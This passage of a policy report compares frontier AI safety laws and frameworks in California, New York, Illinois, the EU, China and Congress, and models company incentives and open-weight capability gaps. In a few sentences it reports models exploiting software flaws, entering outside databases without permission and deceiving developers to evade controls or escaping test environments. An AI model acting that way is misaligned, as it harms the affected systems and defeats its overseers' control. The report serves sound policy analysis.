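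Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that publishes no compliant framework, misleads the public about its risks, fails to report an incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The last provision makes a company's voluntary commitments legally binding, however strict or weak they are. Anthropic's three-day delay with its evaluations in 2024, for example, would have been a violation, though a minor one, but a company that had promised to test its models whenever it thought best could have legally skipped the tests.

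Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. One version, published in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required companies to describe their testing "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the 2030 start date was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped both requirements. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept assessments of internal use out of the public disclosures, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the later changes. Companies now send the state confidential summaries of them instead.

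### The first year under SB 53

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), reviewed the law a little over a year after it passed. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the companies' claims.

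Singer and colleagues note that during that year, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Yet California still had to make basic choices about applying the law, including which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. The choice about detail matters most for convergence. If a paragraph of general principles is enough, every company can comply without giving readers enough detail to compare frameworks.

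Advocates of stronger regulation doubt that the state can do much to check compliance. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", so the attorney general will depend on news stories, whistleblowers and suspicion. The law's text mostly supports this criticism. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks, but SB 53 gives it no power to test a model or reject a framework. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its evaluation capacity.

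The public has little official evidence about the first year. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its anonymised summary of incidents until 2027, and developers don't have to report many of the events that would interest outsiders. Apart from actual catastrophes, an incident is reportable only if it involves a death or an injury, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Assuming nobody was hurt, OpenAI would have had to report its systems' attack on Hugging Face under SB 53 only if the systems had used that kind of deception.

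California has since passed bills on independent audits, which Newsom had signed by mid-September, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. De Boer, in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, describes a scheme to certify auditors, with a full registry due by January 2029, but notes that the scheme doesn't yet require anyone to audit a model.

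### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law but ended up close to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

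California and New York require frameworks to cover the same topics, and Morrison Foerster calls the required frameworks "identical", but the wording differs. The New York text requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic (New York State Senate, 2026), while California only requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. A court could treat the difference as trivial, or it could decide that a company that lists its intentions has described its approach but not how it handles each topic.

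New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office could eventually ask every company for the same facts about its tests, such as the computing budget and the number of attempts. This would make the tests easier to compare than requiring "detail" does. The office has no explicit power to set a common capability threshold.

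Illinois went further, becoming the first state to require an annual independent audit when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditors have the narrow job of confirming that companies comply "with their own standards", according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). New York had passed a similar requirement but removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

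The table shows how the three states compare with the European Union.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, through a voluntary code |
| Outside checking | Company describes its use of outsiders | Company describes its use of outsiders | Annual audit against the company's own framework | Independent evaluation, with exceptions |
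| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who sets the capability thresholds | Company | Company | Company | Company, subject to a separate legal duty to reduce risk |

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the state laws are. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and describes them as a national standard in practice, since developers operate in all three states. Both descriptions fit, because a company can probably write one document for all three laws, though documents can still differ greatly between companies.

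### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies regardless of what they have promised. A developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. EU regulators could therefore object that a company's safeguards were too weak even if it had fully followed its own framework. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European AI Office can designate smaller models. CSIS counted around fifteen models between the two thresholds.

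The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties, so the European Commission had independent experts draw up a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company must have a framework with measurable risk tiers, at least one of which its model has not yet reached. It may proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Every company must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Code comes closer than any American law to prescribing a framework's content, although each company still decides where its tiers begin.

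The requirement for outside evaluation was one of the most disputed parts of the Code. CSIS reports that companies must use independent evaluators unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find suitable experts. Companies complained that the requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group working on technical measures against risk, argued that developers should not "grade their own homework". The exceptions are reasonable in principle, but the second gives a company that wants to avoid scrutiny a reason not to look hard for experts.

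Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers frameworks. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Mistral still had no public framework in mid-2026. The Code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where necessary, so Mistral might have given regulators a framework that outsiders can't see.

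The Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models in August 2026, a year after their duties started. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. By early December the Commission had had this power for only four months, so the prospect of large fines has had little time to change companies' frameworks.

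### Separate documents for regulators

Because of these rules, OpenAI now covers manipulation and loss of control, two of the four dangers in the European Code, in a May 2026 document on its legal obligations. Its Preparedness Framework, which dates from before any of the rules applied, still has no threshold for either.

The rules therefore widened what OpenAI addresses without changing the policy it describes as its foundation. It is less clear whether they influenced Google DeepMind, which added a manipulation threshold to its main framework in September 2025, two months after the EU published the Code. The timing is consistent with European influence, but the company could have been planning the change anyway.

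Keeping two documents may also weaken the effect of SB 53. A company could make ambitious promises in its voluntary policy and cautious ones in the document it writes for regulators, then argue that only the second is legally binding. That argument might fail, because California defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, which could include a voluntary policy. The ban on misleading statements about risk management also applies wherever a company makes them. Until a court or the attorney general takes a position, nobody knows how much of the older voluntary policies the law has made enforceable.

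California's SB 53 also does not stop a company from lowering its standards. A company that makes a material change to the framework the law requires must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need the state's permission. Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause in February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

### China's numerical pass marks

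China regulates AI mainly by controlling what services say to the public. Since August 2023, providers of chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets pass marks for sampled tests. At least 90% of a model's answers must be acceptable, and when tested on a list of questions it should not answer, the model must refuse at least 95%.

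American and European rules set no such definite pass marks. But the Chinese marks mostly concern matters such as political content, discrimination and privacy, and a model could meet them while giving a skilled attacker serious help with a weapon. The standard shows that a government can hold every company to the same numeric threshold when it cares about the outcome and has a cheap test. For severe risks, the cheap tests are the least informative. China has discussed a general AI law for years but had not passed one by early December 2026.

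### Proposals in Washington

Congress had not passed a comparable law by early December either. Unlike the state laws, several congressional proposals would have someone outside the company judge whether its precautions are good enough.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would freeze state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would require large developers to publish a framework and let auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation look for critical safety incidents.

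The July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give licensed auditors the more important task of assessing the "adequacy" of a company's framework, governance and measures against risk. A company with a vague framework could then fail even if it had kept every promise in it. But the auditors would have to decide what level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, which neither the companies nor the standards bodies have settled.

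The bill would also require companies to report more incidents. The forum commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of critical incident need not involve any harm, and concludes that a company would have 72 hours to report any model that broke out of its test environment. The bill would also have government auditors report each year on whether the audit industry is still independent of the companies it audits.

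*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were preparing a bill that took a different approach. Senate negotiators wanted a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking such steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would let the government block models and would override state AI laws.

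A duty of care could make frameworks more alike without prescribing a threshold. If most leading companies had filters to block help with bioweapons, a company without them would struggle to argue that its precautions were reasonable. But industry practice would also help define what is reasonable, so companies could defend a weak practice by showing that their competitors all shared it.

Other proposals would have the government test the models itself. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises a bill that would put the Energy Department in charge of mandatory tests and fine companies at least $1 million a day for not complying. The minimum fine for one day would equal California's maximum for a violation. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce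 Committee, published principles for regulation in October 2026 that include a federal role in testing.

Microsoft joined the supporters of such laws in December. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, with governments setting the standards. It also calls for limits on autonomous AI research that tighten as the risk grows, and laws that would let governments restrict access to computing power in extreme cases. This is a striking position for a large developer, though it would perhaps burden Microsoft less than its competitors. SaferAI does not count Microsoft among the five companies at the frontier, so the tests would apply mainly to others.

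According to CSIS, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has voluntary agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and an executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme for early access. A law making such tests compulsory would give companies a common evaluation, but it would set a common threshold only if it also specified what result should stop a release.

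The fight over state laws will affect how strict any national minimum is. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked senators for binding standards set by the government, not the companies, with states free to add stricter ones. A federal law that overrode state laws would make requirements more uniform, but if it only required companies to publish a framework, it could remove Illinois's audits and New York's requirement for detail. Some defenders of the state laws think publication is the right first step. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

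No federal law is likely to pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, who sees support in both parties for safety requirements and possibly for independent testing.

### Higher minimums and vaguer promises

A law can help most where voluntary pressure has failed. Nvidia, for example, had no capability thresholds in METR's comparison, but it will have to describe some if it trains a model above California's computing cutoff. However, the law's revenue requirement excludes small developers, even if they release the weights of capable models for anyone to download.

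Results at the weaker companies already under SB 53 are not encouraging. The law probably covers xAI, if estimates of how much computing the company uses are right. Yet five months after the law took effect, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still thought that xAI's thresholds barely constrained it. SB 53 punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks, so it does little to restrain a company whose framework is that loose.

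The same rule also gives careful companies a reason to promise less. Suppose a company sets itself a precise testing schedule and has a 20% chance of missing a deadline in a given year. If outsiders would notice one lapse in ten, the yearly chance that someone catches it in a violation is 2%. If an annual audit catches nine in ten, the chance rises to 18%:

0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

A competitor that promised only to test "appropriately" would face almost no such risk in either case. Audits like those in Illinois therefore make precise promises riskier, although they also make companies much more likely to keep the ones they have made.

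Some evidence suggests that commitments have become vaguer, but it doesn't clearly show that SB 53 is the cause. Google DeepMind and xAI loosened their frameworks before the law took effect. Anthropic did so shortly afterwards but gave other explanations. All three had reasons to want more flexibility even without a legal penalty.

The fines are probably too small to matter much in either direction. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company under the main provisions of SB 53, and far less for the leading developers. A public finding that a company had broken its safety policy could hurt more, especially now that Anthropic has shareholders who might sue. This risk gives lawyers a reason to remove any commitment from the policy that the company might not keep.

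Lawmakers can reduce this incentive to be vague by making vagueness risky too. New York does this to a small extent by requiring detail, and Europe does more by requiring companies to reduce risk regardless of what their frameworks promise. The FRONTIER Act would go furthest in the United States, because a company could no longer protect itself by promising little. Its auditors would still need a way to judge whether a threshold is adequate, and without a common measure, two auditors could approve very different frameworks.

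## Whether differences let weaker standards persist

The laws and pledges adopted so far leave some capable developers free to do much less on safety than others. How much this matters to everyone else depends on how harm would happen and how competition affects the more careful companies.

### The weakest-developer argument

If five companies have equally dangerous models and four of them block every request for help with a weapon, a determined attacker will turn to the fifth. Protection against that attacker is therefore only as good as the safeguards at the least careful company.

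With accidents, every company's risk adds to the total. Suppose, purely for illustration, that four companies each have a 1% chance per year of catastrophically losing control of a model, a fifth has a 10% chance, and the chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.90 ≈ 13.5%

If the four careful companies eliminated their risk, the total risk would still be 10%. Halving the fifth company's risk instead would lower the total more, to about 8.7%.

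The argument applies only to developers whose models are dangerous enough, because a company with no safeguards and a weak model adds little risk. Attackers don't compare every model on the market, so a careful company's safeguards still stop some of them.

Competition could also pull the more careful companies toward the least careful one's level.

### A two-company example

The payoffs below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. They represent how well each company does overall, counting profit, reputation and safety. Each company chooses strict or lax safeguards. The two cases differ only in what a company gains by being lax when its rival is strict.

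| Choices | Temptation case (A, B) | Trust case (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A strict, B lax | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| A lax, B strict | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both lax | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the temptation case, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, A gains 1 by being lax whether B is strict (4 instead of 3) or lax (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B. Both therefore choose to be lax and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were strict. A promise to be strict doesn't help, because each company would gain by breaking it.

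A penalty above 1 for laxity reverses the result. With a penalty of 1.5, a lax company gets 2.5 against a strict rival and −0.5 against a lax one, so strictness is the better choice either way. If a regulator catches only one lax company in four, the penalty has to be above 4 for the expected penalty to exceed 1.

In the trust case, a company that is lax alone gets only 2. A strict company facing a strict rival now has no reason to change, since 3 is more than 2. But a lax company facing a lax rival has no reason to change either, since 1 is more than 0. Both outcomes are stable, and which one the companies reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will be strict with probability q, strictness pays better when

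3q > 2q + (1 − q), which means q > ½

A therefore needs to be more than 50% confident in B. Outside evaluators or shared test results could provide that confidence without any penalty.

Trust can fail if even one company is more tempted to be lax. Suppose A's payoffs come from the trust case, but B would still get 4 by being lax alone. B will be lax whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will be lax too. A large enough penalty on B alone would fix this, as long as A believed it would work.

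The dispute over voluntary standards is partly about which case describes the real situation. People who want binding rules usually have something like the temptation case in mind. The race-to-the-top argument is in effect that recruits and customers punish lax companies enough to create the trust case.

Companies' statements are consistent with both the trust case and the temptation case. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have expressed support for the option of a pause. But they want well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms, and none has committed to going first. A sincere company in the trust case would make exactly this offer, but so could a company in the temptation case that expected the conditions never to be met, since it would then never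 have to pause.

### Developers with weak frameworks or none

SpaceXAI has changed its framework since the institute's reviewers criticised it on evidence from before 4 June 2026. The new version, which still uses the company's old name (xAI, 2026), took effect on 30 June. It covers the four dangers in the European Code of Practice and cites the Code as the source of some of its terms. The company commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year. It also promises to develop or release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, whereas METR had found no condition for halting development in an earlier version.

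This brings SpaceXAI closer to its peers in form, and the references to the Code suggest that European rules helped. The content is still vague. The rules for accepting a risk mention tiers and safety margins but give no figures, although xAI (2025) said in August 2025 that its framework outlined "quantitative thresholds". Many of the measures are ones the company "may" take, such as temporarily shutting down a dangerous system. The reviewers' main complaint, that the thresholds barely constrain the company, probably still applies.

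| Developer | Published framework? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Yes | New version since June 2026, with no figures for acceptable risk |
| Mistral | None by June 2026 | Signed the European Code, so regulators may have an unpublished one |
| Z.ai | None by June 2026 | Signed the Seoul commitments |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | None by June 2026 | Did not sign the Seoul commitments |
| 01.AI, MiniMax | None by December 2025 | Signed the Seoul commitments |
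| Moonshot | None on METR's list | Did not sign the Seoul commitments |
| Cohere, Naver, Nvidia | Yes | No capability thresholds in December 2025 |

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that 17 Chinese companies endorsed a set of AI safety commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was missing from a second round. It also describes a detailed risk management framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published with Concordia AI. Chinese companies therefore have a local framework to copy, but the leading ones have not published their own.

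A company without a framework can still take precautions. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, after discovering how well the model could find and exploit security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Z.ai wrote on the model page, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". October headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mention a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on cyber offence for Kimi, Moonshot's model family.

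Z.ai's two-week delay is mild evidence against the most pessimistic version of the weakest-developer argument, since no framework required it. But the precaution was temporary, and anyone could download GLM-5.3 afterwards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models.

### How far open-weight models trail

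Users can download the weights of open-weight models, which lets them run the models privately, adapt them and rely on them not to change. Some safety research also needs access to the weights. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently gives up most of its safeguards when it releases the weights. The developer can no longer monitor every user, ban anyone or withdraw the model, and users can often train away the model's refusals.

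The gap between these models and the best closed ones therefore limits how long other companies' restrictions can keep an ability out of attackers' hands. Estimates of the gap mostly range from three to ten months, depending on the test:

- **General ability:** Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored as well as the best public closed model of 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.
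- **Hacking:** AISI measured a gap of four to seven months for models released by June 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months.
- **Public and private tests:** *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones.

The gap is not clearly closing. It narrowed on AISI's hacking tests, but Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer.

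Moonshot's Kimi K3 would have crossed the lowest cyber floor in the common standard that Anterola and colleagues propose, about three months after GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview did. In July 2026, British and American government testers gave the model ten attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, with 100 million tokens per attempt. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the attack once, which would have been enough to cross the floor, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot planned to release the weights within days.

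Kimi K3 was still much weaker than the leading American models, averaging 17 of the 32 steps compared with their 28.5. On a separate test with 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code. The leading models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Restrictions on those models therefore still limited access to capabilities that attackers could not get by downloading a model.

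But weaker models can be dangerous too. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Weaker models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at its network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

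If the gap in hacking ability stays at six or seven months, an open-weight model would match Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, by about March or April 2027. This projection is rough, and AISI warns that past gaps don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. A delay of a few months still helps if defenders use it to repair their systems. It helps much less against biological weapons, because defenders can't patch people's bodies as they patch software.

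Open-weight releases also raise the baseline against which frameworks such as Microsoft's measure risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let companies weaken their standards together.

### What laxity has cost

If customers or recruits punished companies for weak safety, those near the bottom of the rankings should show signs of it. The limited public evidence shows few such signs so far.

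SpaceXAI is the best case because its parent company had to disclose financial details before selling shares. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the company a failing grade on current harms, citing reports that people used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images, including of minors. Yet WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (2026) reports that revenue from subscriptions to Grok and the social network X rose by $365 million in 2025 and by another $177 million in early 2026. Advertising sales fell by $100 million in the same quarter, and SpaceX blamed the drop on an overhaul of its advertising tools. Swift's *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (2026) reports that the filing also describes legal and regulatory risks around Grok, so some costs may come later.

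Chinese open-weight developers have gained users too. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the summer of 2026 as a breakout period for such models, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Customers who wanted safer Chinese models would find it hard to choose them. CAICT, a Chinese government institute, has found serious risks in some Chinese models, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that the institute anonymised most of the results.

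Anthropic's caution has lost it a contract and given a rival a sales opportunity. It lost the Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, though that dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, not capability thresholds. Anthropic also restricted access to Mythos, and European institutions were mostly unable to get it. The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026) describes an attempt to serve them by Mistral, which has no published framework.

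Governments have not consistently penalised weak safety standards either. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its June release. Anthropic had added safeguards to the model. Restrictions based only on a model's capability give companies no extra reason to be careful.

Still, Cloutier and colleagues report that Anthropic, whose framework gets the best grades, had annualised revenue above $65 billion. A strict company therefore gets more than the zero in the example. But the evidence doesn't show that a lax company gets less than it would by being strict, which the trust case requires.

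There is even less evidence about talent. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw no sign of a meaningful safety team at SpaceXAI. Safety researchers may be avoiding the company, or it may not have tried to hire them. Either way, any shortage of them hasn't stopped it from building some of the most capable models.

### The case for letting companies differ

A common standard written now could also lock in a mistake, because the science of measuring AI risk is young, especially in biology. Stelling and colleagues criticize vague promises but accept that leaving companies discretion may be a practical response to this uncertainty.

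Different approaches can also show what works. When one company adopts a practice, others find it harder to claim that the practice is impossible. If every company had copied the top-scoring framework in SaferAI's comparison, they would all have scored 34%, and some of the better provisions in other companies' frameworks would not exist.

This argument would be stronger if companies treated their differences as experiments. Others learn very little from an experiment if they can't compare its results, and companies often don't publish their token budgets, elicitation methods or failures. Companies also tend to leave out the same difficult work. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run uplift trials with people on the flagship models it assessed.

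A shared test could also fail everywhere at once if developers trained their models on it, deliberately or by accident, until it no longer measured anything useful. Open-weight models look closer to the frontier on benchmarks whose questions are public than on private ones, which may be a sign of this.

Suppose three companies each have a dangerous model, and any one test misses the danger 10% of the time. If they all use the same test and it has the same blind spot for all three models, there is a 10% chance that everyone misses the danger. If each uses a different, independent test, the chance that all three miss it falls to 0.1%. But the chance that at least one company misses it rises:

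1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

If one undetected model is enough to cause a catastrophe, giving each company its own test makes things worse. It would be better to run all three tests on every model and act if any of them raises an alarm. Each model would then go undetected 0.1% of the time, and the chance of missing at least one of the three would be about 0.3%. This would produce more false alarms, and real tests are never fully independent, but the example suggests that every model should have to pass several different tests, rather than each company using a different one.

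A common standard may also settle at the lowest level everyone will accept. If each company can block an agreement, the least willing one effectively sets the terms. Anterola and colleagues chose the more lenient of two research-speed thresholds for this reason, and California's law left out the halting conditions that constrain companies most. A low standard can then become a target. A company that once had to defend its own judgment can say it complies, and its managers can ask why they should pay for anything more.

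### What a common floor would change

Anterola and colleagues reply that a common minimum still lets any company set stricter rules. This answers the objection that common standards forbid better ones, but it only partly answers the worry about low standards, because companies may still face pressure to weaken their own rules.

However, that pressure also exists when there is no minimum standard, and without one, nothing limits how far safeguards can decline. A low minimum would do harm only if it gave companies an excuse to weaken safeguards they would otherwise have kept. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by raising the minimum on a fixed schedule and requiring companies to publish how far their safeguards exceed it.

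A minimum standard could also allow testing methods to keep improving. Where nobody can justify a numerical threshold, as in biology, the standard could require several kinds of test and full reporting of how the company ran them. Companies could still try additional tests, and others could learn from the results.

A minimum standard with a shared way of measuring could be enough in the trust case, because companies could see that their rivals were being strict. In the temptation case, there must also be a penalty. Anterola and colleagues expect enforcement only once an oversight body has the power to audit companies and impose consequences.

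Such a body would also need some influence over developers in China, where the leading open-weight model comes from. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials in Beijing did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. That could change, since Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that China may introduce different rules for different levels of risk. If China keeps allowing such releases, a minimum standard that binds only American and European companies could still slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but could not prevent developers elsewhere from releasing models with those abilities a few months later.
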